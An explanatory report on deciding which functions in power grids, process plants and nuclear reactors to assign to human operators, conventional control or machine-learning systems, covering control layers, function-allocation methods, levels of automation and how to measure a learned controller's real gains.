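# Deciding which functions in critical infrastructure to hand to machine-learning systems

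## What a control system does, and the three candidates for each job

A control system keeps a physical process, such as a power grid, a chemical reactor or a water works, in the state its owners want while conditions around it change. Sensors measure the process, a person or a device decides what to do next, and valves, pumps, breakers and generators act on the process. Engineers call the programmable equipment in this chain operational technology, to distinguish it from office computing. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines control as making active use of a process's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay close to their set-points. A set-point is a target value, such as 8 bar for the pressure in a vessel.

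The job of holding a flow or a pressure at its target has stayed the same, but the decisions involved have passed from people to machines before. When process control became a discipline, around 1920, large continuous plants had one operator for each valve, which soon proved impractical. The first automatic controllers could only switch on or off, and they made the process oscillate. Later, proportional controllers moved the valve in proportion to the error, but they left a steady offset that an operator had to correct by hand. Manufacturers then added "automatic reset", which made that correction without the operator.

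A function is a job defined by its result, whoever or whatever does the work. Function allocation means deciding which agent performs each function, or each part of one. The three candidates today are conventional control, which follows rules or equations that engineers wrote explicitly; a human operator; and a learned system, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation. Engineers have to choose function by function, because a learned system that forecasts tomorrow's demand well may be a poor choice for tripping a turbine.

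### Layers and time scales

Several agents share the job of holding a grid's frequency steady. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, compares a grid to a water system in which the generators are pumps and the frequency, normally 60 hertz, is the level in the tank. When a large generator fails, the frequency drops. The inertia of the spinning machines slows the fall, and governors on the remaining generators automatically raise their output. EE Power's *Frequency Control in a Power System*, a trade article, puts this response at 15 to 30 seconds. Over the following minutes, a control computer shifts the output of selected plants and the dispatcher adds manual changes. PS-Wiki's *Secondary Control* reproduces a NERC definition that counts both as one service. Restoring the reserves comes last, and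 only when the grid operator asks for it.

Low (2022), in lectures at Caltech, and Skogestad, in an article for Control Global (2011), give typical times for many of the other layers:

| Layer | On a grid | In a process plant | Usual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection and trips | Relays open breakers: milliseconds to seconds | Safety systems shut valves or stop units: often seconds | Conventional, on separate equipment |
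| Regulating loops | Governors, voltage regulators: up to about 30 seconds | Flow, pressure, level and temperature loops: seconds | Conventional |
| Supervisory set-points | Automatic generation control: minutes | Coordination of the loops: minutes | Conventional, with manual changes |
| Dispatch and optimisation | Sharing load among running generators: 5–15 minutes ahead | Local optimisation: an hour; site-wide: a day | Software on grids, often people in plants |
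| Scheduling | Choosing which generators to start: 12–36 hours ahead | Production schedules: weeks | People with software |
| Forecasting, diagnosis, maintenance | Minutes to months | Minutes to months | People, statistics and, increasingly, learned systems |

Each layer of control sends set-points to the layer below. This works only if the upper layer is much slower, and Skogestad's rule of thumb is a factor of 4 to 10. A simple loop with time constant τ covers a share 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the distance to a new set-point in time t, or 63% after one time constant and 98% after four. If the upper layer is four times slower, the loop has therefore nearly reached one set-point before the next arrives. At a ratio of about three or less, the two layers start to interact and resonate. A learned system can take over the set-points and leave the fast loops underneath unchanged, but if it sends new set-points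 every few seconds to loops that need a minute to settle, the two layers will interfere with each other, however good its model is.

According to Skogestad, most plants have no automatic optimisation layer. People do that work, or engineers build some of it into the control layer. A learned system in the upper layers would therefore often assist or replace a person, while one in the lower layers would replace a controller that already works.

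### The conventional tools

The standard device in the regulating layer is the PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, on sale in general-purpose form since 1939. It takes the error e, the set-point minus the measurement, and computes the valve position

u = u₀ + K · (e + (1/Tᵢ) ∫e dt + T_d · de/dt).

The first term in the bracket reacts to the present error. The integral term removes any lasting offset, a correction operators once made by hand and called manual reset. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing. Once an engineer has set the three numbers K, Tᵢ and T_d, anyone can calculate the controller's output for a given error signal.

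Model predictive control handles many inputs and outputs together. At every step, a computer uses a model of the process to predict the outputs some way ahead and searches for the series of input moves that minimises an objective. For a single variable, the objective is roughly Σ [q(y − yₛ)² + r(Δu)²], where q penalises distance from the set-point yₛ and r penalises abrupt moves. The search respects limits on valves, temperatures and so on. The computer applies only the first move, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Refineries and petrochemical plants were using the method widely by the end of the 1980s, but other process industries adopted it more slowly than expected. Engineers usually build the model from experiments on the plant, so conventional control uses data too. But they choose the model's form, normally linear, and write out the objective and the limits so that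 a reviewer can read them.

An interlock is a fixed logical rule that blocks or forces an action. For example, it can prevent a pump from starting while its suction valve is shut. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves, separate from normal control, and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit. This action is called a safety function, and each event that requires it is called a demand. Because such a system may go years without a demand, standards grade it by the highest probability of failure allowed when a demand occurs.

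### Where learned systems sit now

Industrial engineers often sort equipment by the Purdue model, which ranks it by distance from the physical process. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, level 1 the local controllers, and level 2 the supervisory computers and operator screens for one process or line. Level 3 holds site-wide systems such as the historian, a database of past measurements, and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, used this model in their joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance places predictive machine-learning models typically at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

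The individual entries are more modest than the phrase "levels 0 to 3" suggests. At level 0, the field devices mostly supply training data. Some level 1 controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. At levels 2 and 3, models give early warning of equipment trouble, predict maintenance needs and make recommendations to operators. Apart from load balancing and maintaining the safe state, nearly all of these uses produce information for a person to read. The agencies' table also mixes established uses with potential ones, so it is not a list of actual deployments. A function's Purdue level is a poor guide to its consequences. For example, a demand forecast from a business server can determine which generators start the next day.

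ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that forecast the charge in grid batteries and the demand of large flexible customers in Texas, where ERCOT manages about 90% of the electric load. The tools average the results of seven kinds of model to forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps.

### Rules, data and judgement

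Engineers can read a conventional controller's behaviour from its design, but they have to infer a learned system's behaviour from how it performs on data. Relays, the devices that detect faults on a grid and disconnect the faulty part, show the difference. In *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, IEEE protection engineers Hu, Mulawarman and colleagues (2023) point out that a relay is already a classifier. It derives a feature such as impedance from the measured current and voltage, compares it with a threshold, and decides between "fault" and "no fault". An engineer sets that threshold from physics, system studies and experience, whereas a training algorithm learns its decision boundary from data, often using transformed quantities that have lost any direct link to the physics.

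Hu and colleagues therefore ask two questions of anyone who wants to replace a relay with a learned classifier. If the classifier uses the same features as the relay, why would it do better? If it uses more abstract features, with no visible relation to the physics, why would those work better? They would rather add learning where the physical models are imprecise or missing. One of their existing applications is a neural network that detects when a secondary arc has gone out. After a breaker disconnects one phase of a line, the live phases beside it can keep an arc burning at the fault, and reclosing the breaker too early fails. The job is narrow, and engineers had struggled to do it well with conventional methods.

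Engineers can inspect conventional control systems, but they may not have done so. Older lecture slides from NTNU, the Norwegian university where Skogestad works, describe many PID loops as poorly tuned, most commonly because they were left on default settings and in some cases because the gain has the wrong sign. A learned system can look impressive when compared with a poorly tuned loop.

Operators bring judgement. They can see that a reading makes no sense, remember that a crew is working on a line, or deal with a situation that no rule covers. But their speed and attention are limited. Nobody can clear a short circuit by hand in a tenth of a second, or watch the thousands of control loops in a chemical plant. According to *Real Time Grid Management*, measurements reach a grid control room every few seconds, with varying delays, no time tags and unknown errors, and operators have traditionally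 reacted to conditions as they see them.

Learned systems differ from one another as much as they differ from a PID loop. A supervised model learns from examples with known answers, such as past weather paired with past demand, and engineers can test it on records they held back from training. A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It normally trains in a simulator, since few owners would let it experiment on a live plant. Its quality therefore depends on the simulator and on how well the reward captures what the owners want. Old records are a weaker test of this kind of controller because its own actions change what happens next. ERCOT lists voltage and frequency control among the possible uses of reinforcement learning, though the applications it describes as its own are in forecasting and market-anomaly detection.

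Language-model agents take instructions in ordinary words, plan steps and call other software. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. In August 2025 ERCOT named limited domain-specific training data and a lack of adaptation to physical principles among these agents' weaknesses. Language models have improved fast since then, and parts of that list are probably out of date. The wide range of outputs an agent can produce is a more lasting problem. A simple check can keep a demand forecast within limits because the forecast is a number, but an agent with access to tools may issue a command that nobody thought to check for. CISA and its partners advise against using language models for safety decisions.

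### Degrees of handing over

Anyone who chooses a learned system must also decide how much of the function to give it. The system can inform, recommend, act within limits, act alone, or serve as the last protection. The first two are advisory uses, in which a person acts on the output. The other three are closed-loop uses, in which the output controls equipment directly. The agencies urge caution with closed-loop systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

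Voltage control shows what changes from one degree to the next. *Primary power control*, from the Slovak transmission operator SEPS, describes regulators that hold the voltage at generator terminals, a secondary control that holds it at chosen points of the grid, and optimisation software at the dispatching centre that coordinates those points. If load grows too far, these controls reach their limits and the voltage collapses. Hu and colleagues describe a set of learned models that uses synchronised measurements to predict the loadability margin, which is how much more load a grid can carry before that happens. They tested the models on standard test networks with 14 and 118 nodes. A grid operator that installed such a system could use the same trained model at every degree and change only what its output is connected to.

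A margin used to inform dispatchers appears on a dashboard. The grid operator needs to know how accurate it is, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether dispatchers look at it. A bad prediction does limited harm as long as other indicators stay on the screen.

In the recommending role, the software also suggests an action, such as switching in a capacitor bank at a particular substation. The dispatcher must judge the advice in the minutes available, without seeing how the model arrived at the margin. If dispatchers accept nearly every suggestion, the system is effectively closed-loop.

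Next, the software changes the voltage set-points itself, and a conventional check rejects anything outside a narrow band. Much of the proof of safety now concerns the band instead of the model. Someone has to show that every permitted combination of set-points is tolerable with any line out of service. They also have to name the fallback, which is the agent or mode that takes over when measurements stop arriving.

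Without the band, the software acts alone and the safety case depends on the model. The model has to work reliably across the whole operating range, including with solar farms built after it was trained. Drift, the loss of accuracy as the grid moves away from the training data, was only a nuisance when the model fed a dashboard, but here it can bring the grid closer to collapse because no person stands between the model and the grid.

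The last protection system uses the same prediction to disconnect customers when the margin falls below a threshold. Hu and colleagues include voltage-stability protection among the candidate uses of machine learning. They also describe the trade-off in any protection system between dependability (never missing a real emergency) and security (never tripping without cause). A missed collapse can black out a region, and a false trip cuts off a town unnecessarily. Real collapses are so rare that most training examples would have to come from simulation, and being right on 99% of ordinary days is weak evidence that the system will work in a real collapse. The grid operator needs to know the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system does nothing when the voltage is collapsing. Performance on ordinary days cannot establish that probability.

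## Methods for dividing functions between people and machines

The best-known guide to function allocation is a two-column list that the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in a 1951 report on air-traffic control. One column lists what people do better than machines: detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. The other lists what machines do better: responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine work, calculating, storing information briefly and then erasing it, and doing many things at once. A designer assigns each function to people or machines according to the column it matches.

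The list is weak because it compares abilities in general, while a designer has to assign a particular job in a particular plant. Pattern recognition is in the human column, but a relay has to recognise a short circuit before any person could react. Judgement is also in the human column, but the list does not cover whether the operator on shift will have the readings needed to make that judgement, or will be dealing with ten other alarms.

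Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology*, collect further criticisms of Fitts's list. People and machines usually cooperate on a function, so assigning it to one or the other is artificial. Designers who automate everything they can may leave operators with an odd mix of remaining tasks. The list is also more than 70 years old. Its age matters most for machine-learning systems, because companies often buy them to recognise patterns, an ability that Fitts credited to people. Kovesdi and colleagues still regard the list as a useful starting point, and later standards developed from it.

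### The 1983 nuclear method

*A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission a more systematic procedure. Pulliam and his colleagues had looked at earlier methods and found none that would work in a nuclear control room. Some relied on standard human-performance data that did not exist. Others covered only visible manual work, such as typing or piloting a vehicle, whereas control-room operators spend most of their time reading instruments, comparing them and predicting what the plant will do.

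Pulliam and colleagues rate each function twice, once for how well people could perform it and once for how well a machine could. They use separate ratings because they do not assume that a machine must be good at whatever people do badly. People and machines can both sort objects by size at low speed, and neither are well suited to weighing many conflicting values. Each function is plotted as a point on a diagram, with human performance on the horizontal axis and machine performance on the vertical axis, and the region it falls in suggests what to do with it.

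| Human performance | Machine performance | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Acceptable | Automate |
| Acceptable | Unacceptable | Give it to operators |
| Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Redesign the function, or keep it only as a last resort |
| Acceptable | Clearly better | Automate, unless something else overrides |
| Clearly better | Acceptable | Give it to operators, unless something else overrides |
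| Acceptable, about equal | Acceptable, about equal | Decide on cost, preference or experience with proven designs |

The diagram has no numbers on it. Each axis sums up many different qualities, and Pulliam and colleagues saw no reasonable way to scale either of them or to fix the boundaries between regions. In practice, a small team of engineers and human-factors specialists places each function by judgement, with help from experienced operators and records of similar plants. The team works through a series of questions in a recommended order:

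1. Is automation mandatory? It is if the working conditions would harm a person, if the job needs more speed or analysis than people can manage, or if law or safety policy requires it.
2. If so, is automation feasible? There has to be a workable engineering approach with acceptable cost, delivery time and reliability. Otherwise the team redefines the function or looks for another engineering solution.
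3. Is a human mandatory? Law or a labour agreement may require one. People must also keep the decisions that set the plant's goals and start or stop it, and they have to take any function that nobody can automate.
4. If so, can people actually do it? If they cannot, the function again needs a new definition or a new design.
5. Does the function mix parts that need different treatment? The team breaks the work into eight kinds of activity, such as sensing, interpreting, deciding and controlling, and splits the function if the parts differ sharply.
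6. Which is preferred? A clear winner takes the whole function. If there is none, the team can share out the individual steps, or let cost and preference decide.

Two adjustments can move work back to people. The team may give operators a task that a machine would do equally well, because the crew is already present and paid for. It also reconsiders automated tasks if operators would otherwise lose track of what the plant is doing. Pulliam and colleagues give the example of a controller that holds the water level in the pressuriser, the vessel that regulates the pressure of the reactor coolant. During a small leak, the controller draws on reserve water, and the operator may notice nothing until an alarm sounds. The operator then first tries to draw more water from the reserves, which have already run out.

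A round of design can involve several hundred allocation decisions, so the team is supposed to spend only a few minutes on each. It accepts its best first guess, and the chair settles disagreements and records the reasons.

In a second, stricter pass, the team keeps an assignment only if it is reasonably certain that the assignment is a good one. The team checks whether operators can do the mental work, first for each function alone and then for everything that a given plant condition would demand at once. It looks at stress, shift length, heat, noise, and the balance of spending between equipment and people. It also considers whether crew size and training would support the work, whether operators would still know the state of the plant, and whether they would be satisfied with the job. A function that fails any of these tests goes back for redesign.

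In discussing the cost test, Pulliam and colleagues warn that when a design depends on expensive training, managers who need to save money usually cut training and simulators before hardware. Operators then lack the skills that the allocation depends on. The same could easily happen with a learned system whose fallback is a well-practised operator.

### Isolating a ruptured steam generator

In a pressurised-water reactor, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes in each steam generator and boils the clean water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam side and can escape from there into the open air. The plant has to shut down the reactor, close off the damaged generator and keep cooling the core through the others.

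*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review by Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, lists the main steps. The reactor normally trips automatically, with the operator as backup. Operators then follow written procedures to stop the main feedwater to the damaged generator; close its main steam isolation valve, drains and blowdown valves; and redirect auxiliary feedwater to the other generators. The answers to the 1983 questions below are illustrative and do not come from a plant's design record.

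Suppose the team starts with "respond to a tube rupture" as one function. Speed and safety policy make automation mandatory for the reactor trip, but not for closing the valves to isolate the steam generator, which operators do from the control room today. Because automation is mandatory for only part of the function, the team has to split it. The trip goes to the automatic protection system, and the team then assesses isolating the generator as a separate function.

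Suppose also that no law or labour agreement requires a person to isolate the damaged generator. The work consists of noticing the leak, identifying which generator is damaged, deciding to isolate it and moving a series of valves. These parts differ, so the function is split again. The valves move in a fixed sequence, which a conventional sequence controller would carry out faster than a person and without skipping a drain valve, so automation is clearly better for this part.

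It is harder to decide who should identify the faulty generator. Radiation in one steam line and a rising water level in one generator usually indicate the right unit, and simple logic can compare both with thresholds. But an operator may know that one of the radiation monitors has recently been unreliable. If the team rates both the operator and the software as good at this task, it can choose between them on other grounds, and keeping the operators informed is a strong one. A sensible provisional arrangement is for software to display the suspect generator and the evidence, an operator to confirm the identification, and the controller to move the valves while the operator watches and can stop it.

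The second pass raises doubts about letting the controller run the valve sequence once an operator confirms it. During a rupture the crew also has to lower the pressure of the reactor coolant and watch the emergency water injection, so they may only glance at the sequence before confirming it. If a valve sticks halfway through, an operator who has only pressed "confirm" may not know which valves have moved. The controller could pause after each group of valves, or the crew could regularly practise the manual sequence in a simulator. Either change takes time or money, and the team has to assess the function again afterward.

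### How far the method settles the matter

Two competent teams could classify the same function differently. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), international experts concluded that no single, fully deterministic solution to the assignment problem is possible. Their procedure sorts functions into four classes: those that machines must perform, those that machines perform better, those that belong to people, and those that both should share. Designers treat this first sorting as a hypothesis, then re-examine each assignment in light of all the others. Regulation, cost, existing practice, operating experience and public attitudes can all change the result.

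The IAEA guide also points out that designers cannot plan for a fraction of an operator. Automating a task that takes up a tenth of someone's shift may therefore save no wages unless enough other tasks are also automated to remove a whole post. A business case that counts every saved hour as saved wages will overstate the gain.

There is little evidence of how well the 1983 method works in practice. Kovesdi and colleagues found few public examples of its use in real US plants. They also note that the existing guidance mostly assumes a new plant and concentrates on safety, with little on power production. Many machine-learning systems will go into plants that are decades old, where the piping, the vendor's equipment and the crew's habits already limit how functions can be divided.

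Pulliam and colleagues adapted their second pass to existing control rooms. They kept only the tests of mental workload, wider human limits and operators' knowledge of the plant, and tried them on the ventilation system of a fictional plant, Grand Tower No. 2. They warned that nuclear companies rarely preserved early design documents and did not formally record why they had assigned a function to a person or a machine. An engineer who wants to give an operator's task to a machine-learning system may therefore first have to work out why the designers gave it to a person.

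### Levels of automation

The 1983 method can split a function into steps, and levels of automation describe more finely how much of each step a machine performs. Sheridan and Verplank proposed the best-known scale in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea equipment. Its ten levels run from a person doing everything to a computer acting without regard to the person. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time.

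In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added a second dimension by dividing a function into four stages and giving each its own level of automation. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the steam-generator example, the software would do most of the gathering and analysis, the choice would be at level 5, and the valve sequence would be almost fully automatic. A single label such as "semi-automatic" would not show these differences.

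To use the scale, a designer must specify exactly what happens when the operator does nothing. If the crew is too busy to respond at level 5, the damaged generator stays connected and may keep releasing radioactive steam. At level 6, the valves close anyway, and if the software has picked the wrong generator, the plant loses a healthy one. The scale describes the possible arrangements but gives no reason to prefer one, so the designer has to decide which of these errors is worse.

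Much of the research literature recommends a level. According to *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, most of the papers favoured levels 5 and 6, in which machines do the detection and routine work and people keep the decisions. One reason is that people lose skill and awareness when they only watch. Another is that machines lack the judgement and expertise that decisions need. The second reason depends on what machines could do when the papers appeared, in some cases decades ago, and will carry less weight as AI improves. But people would still lose skill and awareness if they only watched an excellent machine.

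### What four decades of research added

The commission's staff wanted to know whether anything published since 1983 should change the regulator's guidance. They searched three databases with 64 keywords and found 8,729 sources after removing duplicates. Screening by title left 2,088, and screening by abstract left 638. After reading the full texts and following up reference lists, they kept 123.

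The count is less complete than it looks because they did not screen the results of any keyword that returned more than 1,000 hits. Broad topics, such as function allocation itself, are the most likely to exceed that limit. They relied on the reference lists to recover what this missed, and 44 of the 102 items they found that way met their criteria. They also left out research on driving, where much of the work on shared control appears, because they considered the tasks too different from running a nuclear plant.

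Of the 123 sources, more than 39% described clearly qualitative methods, which rely on descriptive criteria and often on expert discussion. Mixed methods were the second most common group, followed by quantitative methods, which measure or simulate performance, at nearly 25%. Quantitative methods seemed to appear about five years later than qualitative ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (r = 0.04, p = 0.61), so there is no clear evidence that the field has moved from judgement to measurement. Much of the present literature probably resembles the work of Pulliam and colleagues.

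The staff did conclude that qualitative methods offer no clear fit for a plant that assigns critical safety functions to a mixture of people, automation (including AI), inherent safety characteristics and passive safety features. An inherent characteristic is a physical property that removes a hazard. For example, in large water-cooled reactors the nuclear reaction slows down as the reactor heats up. A passive feature is equipment that works by gravity, natural circulation or a pressure difference and needs no outside power. After a tube rupture, natural circulation can carry heat away from the core while the operators deal with valves. In a sense, natural circulation then performs the cooling function, but a method with one axis for people and one for machines has no obvious place for it.

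Passive features still depend on people. A maintenance crew can leave a bypass valve in the wrong position and disable natural circulation months before anyone needs it. The staff therefore propose a single decision space for operators, AI, active safety systems and passive features, in which a team lists every necessary action before asking who or what should perform it. They think quantitative methods are better suited to this, because a simulation of the plant can include the passive features and show how much work remains for the crew. The proposal is still a direction for research and does not provide a sequence of questions like the one from 1983.

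### Recent schemes for infrastructure

Newer schemes were designed for AI and mostly concern the relationship between the system and the people who oversee it. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four modes of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure.

| Mode | What people do | Suggested uses |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing load within milliseconds, stopping cascading electrical failures |
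| Human on the loop | Supervise, and override if necessary | Steady operation, predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve high-impact actions before they happen | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network |
| Human in command | Set goals, safety limits and rules for escalation | Crises, disaster recovery |

The scheme is useful in practice because it distinguishes "on the loop" from "in the loop". With a person in the loop, the system needs approval before it acts, whereas a supervisor on the loop can override the system but may be too late. Sharma and Pursiainen expect one infrastructure to use several modes at once and to switch between them.

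The paper lists considerations that should guide the choice, including risk, the consequences of error, response time and the operator's mental load, but gives no thresholds or weights. These considerations can conflict. Disconnecting customers to stop a cascade is urgent enough to favour full automation, but serious enough to favour human approval. In the table, speed takes priority, provided safeguards make the automatic action safe. The table is less helpful for an action that must happen within two minutes, which a person could approve but might not have time to understand. The paper is conceptual and reports no tests, and most of its examples by sector are robots that inspect or move things, such as drones that check transmission towers. It gives grid operators little guidance on whether a person or a machine should adjust a voltage set-point.

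Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, cover power grids, railways and air traffic. Their framework comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project in which grid and rail operators take part. It has three modes of interaction:

- Under AI-assisted full human control, the system gathers and combines information and may suggest decisions, but only the operator acts.
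- In joint decision-making, both can observe, decide and act, so each has to know what the other is doing.
- Under full AI-based control, the operator directs a set of simple automatic functions and does not normally intervene in them. If something fails, people must be able to take back control in fine detail.

The framework specifies what each mode requires of the system and its interface, but not which functions belong in which mode. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that each industry and operating situation needs its own division of functions.

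Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply the framework to GridOptions, a tool that operators use daily in a transmission control room. It searches for ways to prevent overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and presents several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each. GridOptions uses only the first and most cautious mode, in which operators still choose and carry out every action, so most of the framework remains a plan. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want evidence that the tool is reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries a more advanced mode, and they note that it cannot yet indicate how uncertain its suggestions are.

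### The objection that functions cannot simply change hands

All these methods assume that a function stays much the same when it moves from a person to a machine. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject that assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* ("MABA-MABA" is short for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Even a careful tally of who does what misses those effects. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how people and automation can work well together.

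In the steam-generator example, an operator who closes the valves one at a time sees from each indicator whether the valve has moved. If a controller takes over the sequence, the operator loses that running check and must instead watch the controller and recognise when it has gone wrong, a function that was not on the team's initial list.

Pulliam and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They denied that people and machines could have fully equivalent roles, because people must keep ultimate control and must know what the automation is doing. In their view, even a safety system that operators cannot override is an allocation to people, because people designed the system or wrote the policy behind it. Their second pass includes checking whether operators would still understand the plant and adding up the demands of all functions. The repeated rounds in the IAEA procedure serve a similar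 purpose. A team that repeats the allocation several times, with real operators in a simulator, will discover many of the new tasks that its first allocation created.

Iteration still misses some problems. A design team that watches operators in their first week with a new system cannot see what they will have stopped checking by the third year. The early rounds also take place largely on paper, before there is anything to try out. Kovesdi and colleagues describe newer methods for designing the cooperation between people and machines directly. In one of them, coactive design, designers check whether a person and a machine can each see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it when necessary.

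Someone still has to decide whether the operator or the controller closes the valve, but the objection means that this decision requires results for the crew and the software working together. If a learned model identifies the damaged generator correctly in 98 of 100 simulated ruptures and an operator does so in 95, a plant owner cannot tell from those figures how the two will perform together. The operator may accept the model's two wrong answers or overrule some of its right ones.

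### Adding a third candidate

The 1983 diagram has one axis for machines, but a plant owner today has to choose between conventional control and a learned system. The two may perform equally well in normal operation but require very different amounts of work to show that they are safe. A third axis could represent this difference. This extension is inferred from the 1983 diagram. Pulliam and colleagues did not propose it, and no trials have tested it.

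The first step stays the same. The team discards any candidate whose performance on the function would be unacceptable. For those that remain, let H, C and L be the yearly value of having the function performed by operators, by conventional control or by a learned system, after normal running costs. Let A be the extra yearly cost of assurance for the learned system compared with the best alternative. It includes testing, monitoring for drift, additional safeguards and keeping the fallback ready. The learned system should get the function only if

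L − max(H, C) > A.

A learned system has to outperform the better of the other two candidates by enough to justify the cost of its assurance. In the 1983 method, the team can decide a near tie on cost or preference. When one of the candidates is a learned system, a near tie normally counts against it, because the extra assurance costs money and doesn't improve performance.

In an invented example, a water works wants to spend less on electricity for its pumps. Compared with the operators' present schedule, a conventional optimiser would save $60,000 a year and a learned controller $85,000, but the learned controller would need extra assurance costing $40,000. The learned controller still looks like a good investment compared with the present schedule. However, it would save only $25,000 a year more than the optimiser, which doesn't cover the extra assurance, so the works should install the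 optimiser. A vendor who compares the learned controller only with current practice would leave out the comparison needed for this decision.

The result can change with scale. Across ten similar works, the learned controller's advantage over conventional optimisers would total $250,000 a year. If the works could share most of the testing, the extra assurance might cost $150,000 for all ten. The learned controller would then be worth having, although a single software fault could affect every works.

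The three values are hard to estimate. C should describe conventional control after proper tuning. H and L should come from tests that include the people who will work with the system, for the reasons Dekker and Woods give. A cautious estimate of L is safer because it allows for drift. The comparison should also include combinations, such as a learned forecast that feeds a conventional optimiser, and a passive feature if the plant can use one. For example, a tank on a hill can hold the pressure in a water network for hours without software or an operator.

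For safety functions, most of the decision is made in the first step, before anyone compares values. For example, a learned classifier for identifying the ruptured steam generator would have to learn mostly from simulations, as would a model that predicts voltage collapse. Simple logic already has a good chance of finding the right generator from radiation and water-level readings. The classifier could therefore improve the result only in the few ambiguous cases, where the simulations are hardest to trust.

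## What learned systems have gained over conventional control

To apply the test L − max(H, C) > A, an owner needs to know how much more a learned system would achieve than the best alternative. But published figures often give the improvement over whatever the plant did before, such as running a controller on its default settings or having an operator adjust valves by hand.

### Measuring a gain

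Suppose a distillation column's product may contain at most 1% impurity. Removing more impurity takes more steam, so the owner wants to run close to the limit. The impurity fluctuates around its set-point with standard deviation σ, and the owner keeps the set-point 2σ below the limit so the product meets the specification about 98% of the time. Each 0.01 percentage point the set-point is lowered adds $1,000 a year to the steam bill. The figures are invented.

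| Controller | σ (percentage points) | Margin below the limit | Yearly cost of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing PID loop on default settings | 0.20 | 0.40 | $40,000 |
| The same loop after retuning | 0.10 | 0.20 | $20,000 |
| Learned controller | 0.08 | 0.16 | $16,000 |

An engineer could have cut the annual cost from $40,000 to $20,000 by retuning the existing loop, and the learned controller cuts it to $16,000. Compared with the retuned loop, the learned controller saves $4,000 a year, or 20%, and the owner should weigh that saving against the cost of assurance. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 60% saving by using the loop before retuning as the baseline.

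Physics limits how much any controller can still save. If a change in the steam valve takes ten minutes to show up in the impurity reading, no controller that relies on the reading can correct a disturbance within those ten minutes. For a roughly linear process, engineers can estimate the resulting floor from ordinary operating records. They describe the deviation from the set-point as a weighted sum of random shocks:

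y(t) = a(t) + ψ₁·a(t−1) + ψ₂·a(t−2) + …

If a valve movement takes d sampling steps to act, feedback cannot affect the first d terms. The smallest achievable variance is therefore

σ²(min) = (1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ²(d−1)) · σₐ²,

where σₐ² is the variance of the shocks. Suppose this gives a floor of σ = 0.075 for the column. The margin would then cost at least $15,000 a year under any feedback controller, and the retuned loop is already within $5,000 of that. A learned system could get below the floor only by using information that the loop lacks, such as a forecast of what the next batch of feed will contain.

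Engineers also have to test both controllers under the same conditions. A cooling plant uses less electricity in a mild autumn than in a hot summer, whatever controls it, so the savings in a before-and-after comparison may come from the weather rather than the software. An owner can switch between the two controllers on randomly chosen days in the field, and engineers can replay identical disturbances and measurement noise for both in a simulator.

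Averages can hide a rare bad day. If a learned controller saves s on a normal day and causes damage D on a bad one, and bad days occur with probability p, the expected daily gain is

(1 − p)·s − p·D.

If a controller saves $200 a day (s) and a bad day costs $100,000 (D), the gain disappears when the probability of a bad day (p) reaches about 0.002, or one day in 500. A controller that fails this often still has an 84% chance of completing a 90-day trial without a bad day (0.998⁹⁰ ≈ 0.84), in which case its owner would see only the $18,000 saving. Engineers can simulate thousands of bad days, but only the kinds they have thought to include.

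### Forecasting

Learned systems have their longest record in forecasting. Utilities have used neural networks to predict load since the 1990s, so a new model may be compared with a forecast that already comes from a learned system. In that case, a better score is not evidence that learning beats conventional statistics.

ERCOT argues that traditional, mostly linear methods cope badly with wind, solar and fast-changing demand. Its published accuracy figures are for two other quantities, the charge in grid batteries and the demand of large flexible customers. In a typical week, the mean absolute percentage error (the average error size as a share of the true value) was 6.2% for battery charge and 6.6% for flexible demand. ERCOT gives no conventional forecast for comparison. Comparing these results with even a crude rule, such as assuming that each hour repeats the same hour of the previous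 day, would show how much of the accuracy came from learning.

The error for flexible demand also rose to 16% between 4 and 7 in the evening, or about 449 megawatts, compared with an average of 185 megawatts over the whole week. Many of these customers cut their consumption when electricity is expensive, which probably makes them harder to predict at that time of day. Solar output is also falling then, and dispatchers have less spare capacity. Battery forecasts were better in the evening than over the whole week, with an error of 4.3%, so the evening problem is specific to flexible demand.

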